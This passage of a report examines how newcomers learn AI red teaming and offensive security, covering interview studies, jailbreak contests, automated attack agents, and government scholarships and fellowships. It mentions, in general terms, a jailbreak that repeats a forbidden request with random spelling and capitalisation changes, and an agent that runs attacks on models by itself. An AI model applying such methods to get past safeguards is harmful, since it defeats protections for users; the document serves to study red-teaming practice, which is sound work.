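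Professionals learned from the amateurs too. One professional team found that its method for attacking older AI systems, whose output was a number, did not suit a system that replied in text. The team started over and did what, in one member's words, "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months. Professional red teamers from different employers also talked to one another in an invitation-only chat group.

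These people had no seniors to teach them, but they learned from others who were only slightly ahead, as the tailors' apprentices in Monrovia did. They could also ask questions, unlike the physicists who tried to build a laser from papers. The main defect of their system was poor record-keeping. Most of the shared knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet, which showed the attempt that worked but not the many that failed.

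The interviews probably make this way of learning look better than it was. Inie and colleagues looked for the most visible people, so they did not interview anyone who had tried for a week and given up. They approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. One of the three researchers had also started out as an interviewee. The models of 2022 were easy targets, and one professional could not remember a model the team had failed to break. This makes it hard to tell a very good attacker from a fairly good one.

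### Young teams in China

Once companies needed people to attack their models every day, some hired beginners. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI, managed the testing or studied it. The average age in the main group of 15 was 26, and the two people in the trial interviews were 19 and 20. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four years. One team consisted of four part-time interns. Another company recruited unusually aggressive users of AI, trained them, and placed them among its professional testers.

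This is a clear exception to the claim that employers hire only experienced people, though it may be temporary. Nobody could have had ten years of experience with generative AI, so employers had to choose among people with little. Some of the 17 were engineers or product managers who tested models as a second duty, so they were new to red teaming but already had work experience. Five were university researchers. The sample is small and grew through personal contacts, so it can't show how common such jobs are in China, let alone elsewhere.

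Employers also seem to have spent their money on experienced defenders. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team (the defenders) of seventeen senior engineers. Ren and colleagues conclude that companies treat red teaming as marginal work and often give it to students, recent graduates and women, who have little power to make demands. A field can therefore have many entry-level roles because employers do not value the work highly.

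### What juniors could learn and decide

The jobs differed greatly in how much they taught. A 27-year-old at a technology company described doing nearly all of the work, from reading about new threats and designing tests with colleagues to running the tests, analysing the results and suggesting repairs to other departments. A 24-year-old at a social media company was one of four people who divided a list of sensitive keywords between them and watched for those words in an AI system's comments. The four met to coordinate but discussed only their assigned words.

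Checking a keyword list is a sensible first task, as sewing on buttons was for the tailors' apprentices. The apprentices then moved on to sewing the pieces together, but a tester who spends a year checking a list learns it well without progressing to harder work. An outside expert on a government project received a list of between four and five thousand terms. An engineer at an online shop said that her company aimed only to be the second-least compliant in the industry. An employer with that aim has little reason to teach anyone how to find a harm that isn't on the list.

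Juniors who found serious flaws got good practice, but they could also learn not to mention some of them. A 22-year-old at an outsourcing firm helped show that an attacker could pause the sensors that fed an AI weather-prediction system, and the defenders had no way to fix it. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win. Most interviewees said that testing began only after the product was built, when a deep flaw meant expensive rework.

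Working closely with experienced colleagues also had a drawback. One researcher said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults suggested by the training, where the developers had already put defences. The naval chiefs who preferred untrained recruits had a similar worry. Attack work may need some people who have not absorbed the defenders' way of thinking, so a red team could benefit from including a beginner, even a slow one.

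Some junior work taught very little and harmed the people doing it. Companies needed people to label violent or pornographic output so that software could learn to recognise it, and most offered no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the pornography work from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This looks like the misuse of apprentices that Lave and Wenger warned about.

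### Students who write the tests

Beginners have also shaped how other people test models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Fifteen were PhD students, one was an undergraduate and one was at high school. Six had about two years' experience of red teaming, seven had one year, and many had only a few months. One interviewee had entered a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and turned the entry into a research project.

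The researchers invited people partly based on how often others had downloaded or cited their work, so the tests were already known to others. In a field this young, someone with a year's experience can write a test that many people use. Companies may differ, and the study has little evidence about them because only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part.

The interviewees struggled to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A model may answer a dangerous question with made-up instructions, which some testers would count as a successful attack and others would not. A foreign researcher in South Korea could not decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them, but one removed about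 100 prompts because he disagreed with the dataset's definition of a copyright violation.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that all their interviewees had a background in computer science and that none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. Adversarial expertise includes recognising a real weakness, and the expert missing in these cases was a lawyer or a doctor. A senior hacker would not have helped much. That could be good news for people who want to enter the field from another profession.

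### What Microsoft's team left to people

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. This helps explain how people without technical training did so well in the first winter.

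But the team tested whole products, and the model was often only one part. In one video-processing application, the serious flaw was an outdated component, a problem security testers have known about for years. Someone who had learned only by talking to chatbots would almost certainly have missed it. People who train for AI red teaming by attacking only models may therefore be preparing for just part of the job, the part that AI tools can most easily do for them.

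The team used software called PyRIT to generate prompts, run attacks and score the replies, which let it test far more than it could by hand. It still relied on specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons. To test how a chatbot treats someone in distress, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines that include examples of acceptable and risky replies. Such examples are good teaching material because they show a novice how an expert judges many cases, without the expert being present.

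Bullwinkel and colleagues were describing their own team and did not compare operations with and without specialists. Models have also improved a great deal since January 2025, so the view that only a human specialist can judge a medical answer needs testing again. The team had already found that a model given safety training only in English behaved surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

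### Prizes, judges and jobs

Public contests let people attack commercial models with the owner's permission and without being hired first. At DEF CON in 2023, Cody Ho, a Stanford computer science student, entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Governments have run contests too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise that was open to all US residents and invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Participants in a later one in Singapore looked for cultural bias in nine languages.

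Contest prizes have grown quickly. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian announced $40,000 in bounties for a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The company's spring 2025 contest, co-sponsored by OpenAI, offered more than $130,000 in prizes and giveaways. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertised a $300,000 challenge to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Beginners in these contests run the same financial risk as those who hunt for ordinary software flaws.

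Some entrants have turned a contest result into a job. Gray Swan (2025) said it had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time staff and some interns from its contests, and had paid entrants over $370,000. IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) reports that Melo won a contest held by another security company, Pangea, which then hired him to attack AI models full-time.

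These cases show that the route exists, but they are little evidence of a beginner's chances of getting through it. IT Brew calls Melo a security tester, so he was probably not new to the field. Gray Swan's totals do not separate newcomers from people who already had security jobs. The company also needs entrants, so it has a reason to advertise its contests as "The Fastest Path to AI Red Teaming Careers". A list of the people it hired and their backgrounds would be far more informative than the total.

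How much an entrant learns depends on who judges the attempts. The spring 2025 contest rewarded speed and quantity, and according to *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, automated judges and the UK's AI Security Institute both assessed attempts. An automated judge can reply at once, which is ideal for practice, but a bare yes or no teaches little, as in capture-the-flag exercises. At a later DEF CON contest, entrants submitted reports to a panel of judges, as the winner recalls in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. They had to persuade the panel that a flaw mattered, which is closer to paid work. Few organisers could afford a panel for thousands of entries.

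Another good format lets entrants hear how others succeeded. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a symposium at the end of an OpenAI contest where the winners presented their work after talks by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A beginner who attended could hear a dozen people explain their reasoning in an afternoon. But organisers mostly hold contests to find out how secure the models are, and they can't always let the best entries circulate.

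### What testers can't publish

When the curl project repairs a flaw, it publishes an explanation within weeks, and anyone can study it. Weaknesses in language models are seldom fully repaired. Microsoft's team writes that the available defences can reduce the risk from certain attacks but can't remove it. If a repair is never finished, there is no obvious time when it becomes safe to explain the weakness to students.

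Organisers and researchers have kept much of their work on attacks private, at least for a time. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest planned to give the entrants' prompts to researchers that September and to the public almost a year later. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed red teamers because they had little hope of watching them work. Companies keep red teaming confidential, and academics usually do so until they publish.

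Beginners end up studying examples old enough to be harmless, many of which no longer work. Like a flaw repaired ten years ago, these examples can still show how an attacker reasoned, but not what today's models get wrong. Testers inside the large AI companies know more about current weaknesses but can share this knowledge only with colleagues, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. Working beside an experienced tester is probably more valuable now than it would have been in 2022, when the best attackers posted everything they found.

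Beginners also need permission to practise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models for research, received no reply, and did not attack those models. A student working alone is unlikely to do better. Contests give permission while they run. At other times, a beginner can download a model whose developer allows such testing and attack it at home, although it will lack the filters and connected software of a commercial product.

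### People, agents and the instructions they receive

AI agents can now do much of the work that a junior AI red teamer might have done. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses and runs the attacks, and writes the report. Human operators used to spend weeks assembling each set of attacks by hand. The agent succeeded in about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, with no human-written code. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which built the agent, and the target was far weaker than the best current models. The success rate is also for the agent alone, so it doesn't show what a skilled person would have found.

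*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that automation has greatly widened the range of tests and made them easier to repeat, but that the reliability of automated judges remains a major challenge. People can't do all the judging instead, because there can be far too much to read. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had helped to run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Somebody still has to check a sample to find where the automated judge goes wrong, and a beginner could learn a lot by doing that and comparing their verdicts with a specialist's.

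Practitioners have been slower than the people who build these tools to trust them. Eleven of the 15 people in Ren's main group had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the tools they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews predate the current agents, so some of the complaints may no longer apply.

A tool can also be useful by giving people ideas. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked 11 industry practitioners to invent characters, such as a particular kind of user, and attack a model with help from an AI that suggested prompts in character. The suggestions led people to try approaches they said they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow them closely. But Deng and colleagues watched people only while they had the tool, so the study doesn't show whether they would still think more widely without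 it. They may not, since the programmers in Anthropic's trial did well enough with AI but then scored lower on the quiz.

To compare people with agents properly, researchers would have to give novices, experts and an agent the same model and the same number of hours, and have specialists judge all the findings without knowing who produced them. They would also have to decide what to tell each group, since that could change the result.

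Feffer and colleagues studied the effect of such instructions. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to more than five hundred words. They took five real sets of instructions written for people and rewrote each nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version against five models, in 22,500 attacks, and another AI judged the 20,812 usable results.

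| What the instructions were like | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm described more narrowly | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

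The gap between examples and definitions fits Polanyi's view that pupils learn from cases what a teacher can't state as a rule, but it is the least reliable result in the table. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. Those two comparisons therefore rest on five texts, however many attacks the AI made, and any other difference between the texts could explain the results. The comparison of broad and narrow descriptions is more reliable because the researchers varied the description themselves, but the differences are small.

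Instructions had a limited effect in this experiment. By one standard measure, the properties the researchers tested explained about 6% of the variation in results. Switching the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching the target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. No people took part, and Feffer and colleagues say simulations can't replace a study of human testers.

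They are still right that an exercise that tests only for physical harm can't show that a model is free of psychological harm. The tester in China with a quarter of a keyword list was limited in the same way, because whoever wrote the list had already decided what he could find. Writing the instructions may be the part of the job that most needs an experienced person, and a junior who only receives them won't learn to write them.

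### How long an intuition lasts

Snap judgements about a model are useful only while models behave the same way. Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw developers block approaches from week to week during the two months of the study. One thought that a well-known attack might have worked only from early to late 2022. By the study's final version in 2025, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because the people who found them had been so open about them.

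Inie and colleagues noticed that specific techniques stopped working sooner than the general strategies behind them, and that later researchers who classified attacks came up with much the same categories. This supports the idea that broader knowledge lasts longer, but less strongly than they suggest, because researchers can keep using a category after every attack in it has stopped working. Still, the similar categories mean that a newcomer in 2025 could have understood an attacker from 2022.

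A simple calculation shows why the difference matters for beginners. Suppose that a tester learns at a steady rate and that changes in the models make half of any knowledge useless every h years. After t years, the tester has reached this fraction of the most they could ever know at one time:

1 − 2^(−t/h)

If half the knowledge expires every six months, a tester reaches 75% of the maximum after one year and 94% after two, so somebody with ten years' experience is barely ahead of somebody with two. If half expires every five years, the tester reaches 13% after one year, 24% after two and 75% after ten. These rates of expiry are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they fit the pattern in the interviews, where people with a year or two of practice did respected work on models, while Microsoft still wanted people who knew about conventional software flaws and medicine.

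An expert's sense of what to ignore can become outdated as well. Microsoft's team found that some attacks aren't worth trying on a small model, which isn't capable enough for them to work, but may succeed on a larger one. The expert who left the shop's login boxes after ten minutes was relying on years in which such boxes had changed little. A model tester who dismisses an approach because it failed last year could be wrong, and a beginner who doesn't know it failed might try it.

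The move from chatbots to agents may have made more old knowledge obsolete than any single update. An agent can send emails or change files, so a tester has to follow a long series of actions that might each look harmless. Of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia's study, 19 had worked on single questions and answers, and they will have to relearn a lot. People with a background in conventional security may find agents more familiar than chatbots, because the damage involves ordinary files and passwords.

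Contest organisers could measure how quickly this knowledge goes out of date, since they have records of the same people attacking successive models. If experienced entrants' lead over newcomers shrinks each time an unfamiliar model appears, much of their skill applied only to the previous model. If the lead persists, employers would have a better reason to pay for experience.

Knowledge of how to attack a particular model goes out of date quickly, which makes it easier for beginners to catch up but gives employers less reason to train them. A firm that spends three months teaching someone how one model behaves may get only a few months of use from the training before a new model arrives. It would do better to teach how to test a guess, judge a result and examine the software around the model, but those skills take longer to learn and are just as useful to a rival that hires the trainee.

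## Agencies, scholarships and fellowships that train beginners

Some sponsors pay to teach skills that any rival could use. This is less risky for governments than for a testing firm because governments can require trainees to work for them for several years afterwards.

### What a military operator costs

The clearest public figures on training time and cost come from the American armed forces. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, relies on specialists called Interactive On-Net Operators. The Navy classes their work as computer network exploitation, which means getting into other people's systems to gather information. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that training and certifying an operator takes between one and nearly three years. Officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person. GAO could not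 make its own estimate because the cost varies with the training contract and the number of students.

In return for training, the Navy and the Air Force require three more years of active service, or about one posting. The Marine Corps required no extra service. Army officers owe three days of service for each day of training. GAO calculated that this would come to 687 days of service, which implies 229 days of courses. Operators often take much longer than that to qualify, partly because of long breaks between courses.

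| Who takes the training | Extra service owed in 2022 | Training cost per year of service owed |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force personnel | 3 years | $73,000–$167,000 |
| Army enlisted soldiers | About 2.4 years (GAO's estimate) | $91,000–$207,000 |
| Army officers | About 1.9 years (GAO's estimate) | $117,000–$266,000 |
| Marines | None | No limit |

The Army struggled to enforce even its shorter service terms. Its regulations didn't list the course, so career counsellors couldn't calculate how much service anyone owed. Some officers spent a year on training worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and left soon after certifying. Becker described the same problem for firms; here taxpayers lose the investment. But the field may lose nothing, because a departing officer can take the skill to a company that wouldn't have trained a beginner. The Army was planning a 36-month obligation when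 GAO reported, and may have introduced it since.

Some of these operators start as beginners. A new Air Force officer can take a basic course of six to nine months, go straight to operator training, and certify about three years after being commissioned. Others arrive with experience, such as enlisted airmen who have spent three years in a cyber unit. Army officials told GAO that they choose people for their skills rather than their formal career field, a method they called "best athlete".

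Outsiders don't know how many good operators this training produces. GAO found that the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps did not count staff by role, so even their own officials couldn't tell whether they had enough people in each.

An obligation also keeps people only until it ends, and then pay matters. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reports that a new bonus scheme was due to cut the pay of some military cyber staff in October 2026. A few days beforehand, the Pentagon let the services keep their old bonuses for another year. Experts had warned that the cuts could damage morale. The cuts would also have given operators near the end of their three-year obligation an obvious reason to leave.

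### Three years of rotations at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, also trains its own civilian staff. NSA's *Development Programs*, a page archived in 2020, describes full-time paid jobs, most lasting three years, in which new staff move between offices. In a 2026 advert, the agency still offered "entry to mid-level" employees tailored training, often alongside other newcomers, and several assignments in different parts of the agency.

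The 2026 advert was for a programme that combines codebreaking with computer network operations. Its trainees also study software engineering and high-performance computing, according to NSA's *Full-Time Work With Full-On Training*. Another advert, NSA's *Digital Network Exploitation Analyst Entry to Experienced Level*, covers two three-year programmes that mix formal courses with varied work. Possible duties range from mapping networks to "performing exploitation and operations on target networks". The advert doesn't specify how soon newcomers can take part in those operations.

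Rotation probably suits attack skills particularly well, because independent hackers seem to get their range from attacking many different programs. A trainee who spends eight months in each of four offices gets some of that variety and still has colleagues to ask. Trainees also benefit from working on real operations. A private firm can let a junior attack only what a client has agreed to, for the week or two the client has paid for. An intelligence agency operates under its own legal authority, and its operations can last for months, so a beginner can start with small tasks.

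When trainees move between offices, each office loses them at about the time they become useful. A firm that bills clients by the day would struggle with this, but the NSA can treat all the offices as one employer and wait three years to benefit from the training.

On its 2020 page, the agency lists the Computer Network Operations Development Program among its entry-level programmes but describes it as being for "highly skilled technical professionals" with a background in low-level programming or security. Someone who had taught themselves at home might qualify, but a complete novice would not. The agency is therefore making experts of people who have already got through the first and least productive stage by themselves. Newly hired mathematicians seem to be closer to true beginners in security, though they already have training in mathematics.

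Secrecy makes the results almost impossible to judge. The public can read what the programmes offer but can't compare their graduates with people who learned elsewhere or find out how many dropped out. Secrecy also makes training a better investment for the NSA, because its staff can't publish write-ups of their operations to show other employers what they have learned. But those employers know the agency's reputation and may hire its staff because of it.

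### Conscripts in Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, can choose people before universities or employers do, because Israel conscripts most Jewish citizens at 18 and the army tests promising teenagers while they are still at school. Men serve for close to three years and women for about two, but recruits who get a place on a long technical course often have to sign up for extra years.

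The 1/e rule doesn't apply to conscripts, because they can't quit halfway for a better offer. The unit can therefore teach 18-year-olds as fast as they can learn, and it pays most of them a conscript's allowance. The burden falls mainly on the recruits, who give up two or three years of wages or study, though they would have had to serve somewhere anyway.

Because most conscripts leave in their early twenties, the unit has to keep training new ones and give them real work quickly. Their instructors are often only a few years older, so recruits learn much as the tailors' apprentices in Monrovia did. The unit does this more from necessity than from any theory of learning. Some recruits have already studied programming and security at Magshimim, an after-school programme backed by the defence ministry for teenagers, especially those who live far from the country's wealthy centre.

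The unit is famous mainly for its former members' later careers. Gil Shwed, who co-founded the security company Check Point, served in it, and so did Nir Zuk, who founded Palo Alto Networks. These careers are well documented, but it is much less certain that they happened because the unit turned ordinary teenagers into experts, which is the common explanation. The army can choose from almost an entire age group, and if it picked the most gifted few hundred and taught them nothing, some would still found successful companies. Former members also leave with friends who can hire them or invest in them, which could help their careers as much as the training does.

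A better test would compare recruits who barely passed the unit's selection with those who barely failed, using scores the army presumably has. The two groups would have had nearly the same ability at 18, so a large difference between them ten years later would be good evidence that the service itself mattered.

Reputation can also hide poor performance. Unit 8200 failed to warn of the Hamas attack of October 2023, and its commander resigned the following year. The unit mostly failed to recognise a threat, which is weak evidence of how well it teaches hacking. But people who had judged the unit by its former members' companies would not have expected the failure.

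### A degree in exchange for government work

CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which the US government set up in 2000, pays for study instead of training people on the job. Students within three years of graduating receive one to three years of tuition, fees and living costs, and must then work for the government for the same length of time. Georgetown University's *Application Information* lists a yearly stipend of $27,000 for undergraduates and $37,000 for postgraduates, plus health insurance and a $6,000 allowance.

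The scheme has awarded more than 6,200 scholarships since 2001, and about 100 universities take part, according to *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. The scheme's placement rate was 92% in August 2025, so the exchange seems to have worked for most of its history.

Students must also spend ten weeks of one summer, or about 400 hours, as full-time interns at a government agency. This is the only time before graduation when the scheme ensures that they work alongside government practitioners. During the internship, the agency can start a security clearance early, and both sides can decide whether to continue.

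Graduates have 18 months to find an approved job. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan that they must repay in full. The law limits how many may work for a state or a city instead. According to a 2023 notice on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, the scheme must aim to place at least 70% of its graduates in federal executive agencies and no more than 20% in other security posts outside teaching.

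The contract therefore binds the student but not the employer. The threat of debt kept graduates from leaving early, and for more than twenty years hardly anyone needed to consider what would happen if the government withdrew.

### When the government stopped hiring

In 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring and cut many existing jobs, including some in cybersecurity. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) explains that hundreds of CyberCorps scholars normally meet dozens of agencies at a compulsory careers fair in Washington each January. The organisers cancelled the January fair and told students to expect one in October, but it never took place, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. Some agencies at a September fair had no jobs to fill, and one student waited hours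 in an online queue before being told this.

Agencies also withdrew offers. One participant told CyberScoop they had lost a job offer that spring, and another said they had lost an internship. In July, officials emailed students, urging them to "Get creative in your search!" By the autumn, more than 200 students had organised to lobby for a solution, without much success.

The students had few options. A doctorate would only postpone the obligation. Military service might count, but nobody CyberScoop spoke to wanted that. One student had obtained an exception to do research at their university. A private employer might pay enough to clear the loan, but the student would be competing with everyone else looking for a first job in security and with experienced people the government had just dismissed.

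The graduates were formally liable for the whole debt, often more than $100,000 each. MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reports that no scholars had moved into repayment by November 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) describes OPM's promise that month of a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time once the government shutdown ended. Graduates who receive a deferment still have to plan for the debt. One master's student spoke of having "risked lifelong debt because of the whims of someone else".

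### The queue in 2026

In February 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, told students at an online fair that it would have 100 internships. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then went without funding while Congress argued over the budget. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that the agency would take no scholarship students as interns that summer. Government Executive (2026) quotes an official who apologised profusely to applicants for letting them down for a second year.

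OPM told CyberScoop in April that it was confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. Its slides from that month showed more than 700 scholars looking for a placement and more than 600 still studying. Those looking for a placement amounted to nearly three years of awards, at the scheme's average of about 250 scholarships a year, and about one in eight of everyone who had ever finished the scholarship. That is hard to reconcile with a placement rate of 92%, unless the rate had dropped since August or OPM calculates it differently.

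On 2 June, Scott Kupor, who directs OPM, told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) that 549 people were waiting in the scheme's talent pool. He described them as highly qualified and vetted, and agencies could hire them without a competition. If the pool and the earlier count cover the same people, more than 150 had found jobs or given up in five weeks. That is decent progress, but far short of nearly all. In the same memo, Kupor offered agencies 911 technology candidates for posts at GS-14, one of the higher civil service grades, so the government was recruiting experienced people while its own beginners were still waiting for jobs.

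OPM has since put more pressure on agencies to hire beginners. Kupor (2026), in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, told them in July to set aside posts and money for people early in their careers, who should make up at least 33% of outside hires in the year from October 2026. The guidance names the scholarship as a source of recruits. But the target covers every occupation, so an agency could meet it without hiring any beginners in security. It is also a share of outside hires, so an agency that hires three people from outside needs only one beginner. Agencies that expect to miss the target have to explain why in writing.

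By September, CISA was hiring again after its cuts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that the agency was giving priority to its operational teams and regional staff. Scholars may be among the 250, but they would still have to wait for clearance. Someone who graduated in May 2025 reached the 18-month limit in November 2026 and, without a job or a deferment, would now owe the money.

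Meanwhile, the scheme has kept recruiting students. It has added AI to the syllabus and changed its name to CyberAICorps. In July, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the first awards under the new name, to 14 universities. This might turn out well, because students who start now will graduate in 2027 or later, when agencies may be hiring normally. But each new scholar adds to the number of people who will need a post, and the award does not pay for anyone to supervise them.

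CyberCorps shows that a scholarship can do little about a shortage of entry-level jobs. The scheme selected able students, taught them and gave agencies a quick way to hire them, but hundreds still could not find jobs when budgets changed. Some participants suggested that the government offer a scholarship only if a job exists at the end of it. That would shrink the scheme in bad years, but the students it turned away would not be left in debt.

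The Pentagon has tried offering paid cyber apprenticeships. In July 2026 it closed applications early after receiving more than 15,000, and it promised more positions within weeks (Graham, 2026). The response suggests that beginners aren't put off by government work when it comes with a job, though it doesn't measure the applicants' quality. Internships are harder to find. The Pentagon's information technology office announced that summer that its Cyber Service Academy was hosting 24 university scholars, and it credited rapid cooperation between agencies for securing the places (DoW CIO, 2026).

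### Fellowships in AI research

In AI, charities and companies have set up fellowships that pay newcomers to do research under an expert. One of the best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), began in 2021. It brings people to Berkeley or London for about three months to work with an established researcher, and those who do well can continue longer. Anthropic began recruiting fellows for a similar scheme in December 2024. OpenAI has run a paid residency for people moving into AI from other fields.

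Some of this research is about attack. In 2024, a group that included MATS participants showed that repeating a forbidden request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization eventually got past the safeguards of several leading models. A year later, people from MATS and the Anthropic scheme tested whether AI agents could break into smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. Fellows on projects like these learn to guess where a system will fail and test their guesses. They also learn why their mentor abandons an idea, something the finished paper wouldn't show them.

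These schemes seldom admit complete beginners. Anthropic didn't ask for experience in AI safety in its first call for applications, but it did expect strong technical skills and fluent programming. Many people who join MATS are graduate students or working engineers. As at the NSA, they have technical experience but are new to the speciality, so the fellowships mostly help people switch specialities.

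Neither scheme requires service afterwards. Anthropic gets published research from its fellows and several months to judge whether to hire them, which is a better test than an interview. The charities that fund MATS want more people in the field and don't mind who employs them, so their funding avoids Becker's problem for as long as it continues.

MATS surveyed its early participants in 2024, and 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The figure is encouraging, but as evidence that the training works, it has the same weakness as the careers of Unit 8200's veterans. MATS chooses people who already want to do this work and are good at it, and participants who had left the field had less reason to answer. Applicants who narrowly missed selection would again make a good comparison, particularly as many of them must have applied to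 other schemes.

### Whether mentors are the bottleneck

For its summer 2026 programme, MATS advertised 120 places and 100 mentors. With so few fellows for each mentor, and many more applicants than places, experts' time looks scarcer than talent. A mentor who spends three hours a week with each of two fellows gives up most of a working day. More funding can't easily buy more of that time, because the people worth learning from are those whose own research is most in demand. But mentors choose their fellows, and some may take only one because they want only one of the applicants.

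Fellowships can produce their own mentors, though slowly. Suppose that each mentor trains two people a year, and that one in ten of them becomes a mentor two years after starting. The number of mentors then grows by a factor λ each year, where

λ² = λ + 0.2

This gives λ ≈ 1.17, so the scheme grows by 17% a year and doubles in a little over four years. If one mentor in ten also leaves each year, growth falls to about 8% and doubling takes between eight and nine years. The rates are invented, but they show how much growth depends on keeping existing mentors. Unit 8200 produces its own instructors much faster because it lets people teach after two or three years. AI fellowships could do the same by having last year's fellows supervise the routine parts of a project, with the expert checking in once a week.

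### Costs, and which schemes could grow

The published costs cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's first fellows were to receive $2,100 a week for six months, and the company budgeted about $10,000 a month for each fellow's computing and other research costs.

| Scheme | Length | Cost of one trainee | Service owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military on-net operator | 1 to nearly 3 years | $220,000–$500,000 | 3 years in the Navy and Air Force |
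| CyberCorps postgraduate, Georgetown | 1 to 3 years | $43,000 a year, plus tuition and health insurance | Same length as the scholarship |
| Anthropic fellow, first call | 6 months | About $115,000 | None |

The fellowship costs about $19,000 a month. A military operator could cost anywhere from about $6,000 a month ($220,000 over three years) to about $42,000 a month ($500,000 over one year). More than half of the fellowship's cost is computing and other research expenses, which a red team would have to pay for anyway. None of the figures includes the time of mentors or supervisors, which a small testing firm would find hardest to spare.

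CyberCorps is the easiest program to enlarge, because universities can admit more students as soon as there is funding. NSF allows up to $2.5 million for each scholarship award. A postgraduate's stipend and allowance come to $86,000 over two years, so one award would support fewer than 30 such students even if tuition were free. But doubling the awards would mostly add to the hundreds of graduates already waiting for jobs.

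Agency programmes could take more people only if operational teams agreed to supervise them and the clearance system could process the extra applications. Other countries would find it very hard to copy Unit 8200 without conscription. Apprenticeships already have plenty of applicants, so their growth also depends on finding supervisors.

The US government's cheapest way to expand in 2026 was to hire the 549 people in the June pool, whose education it had already paid for. An agency that hired one would only have to pay a salary and find an experienced colleague with some time to spare.
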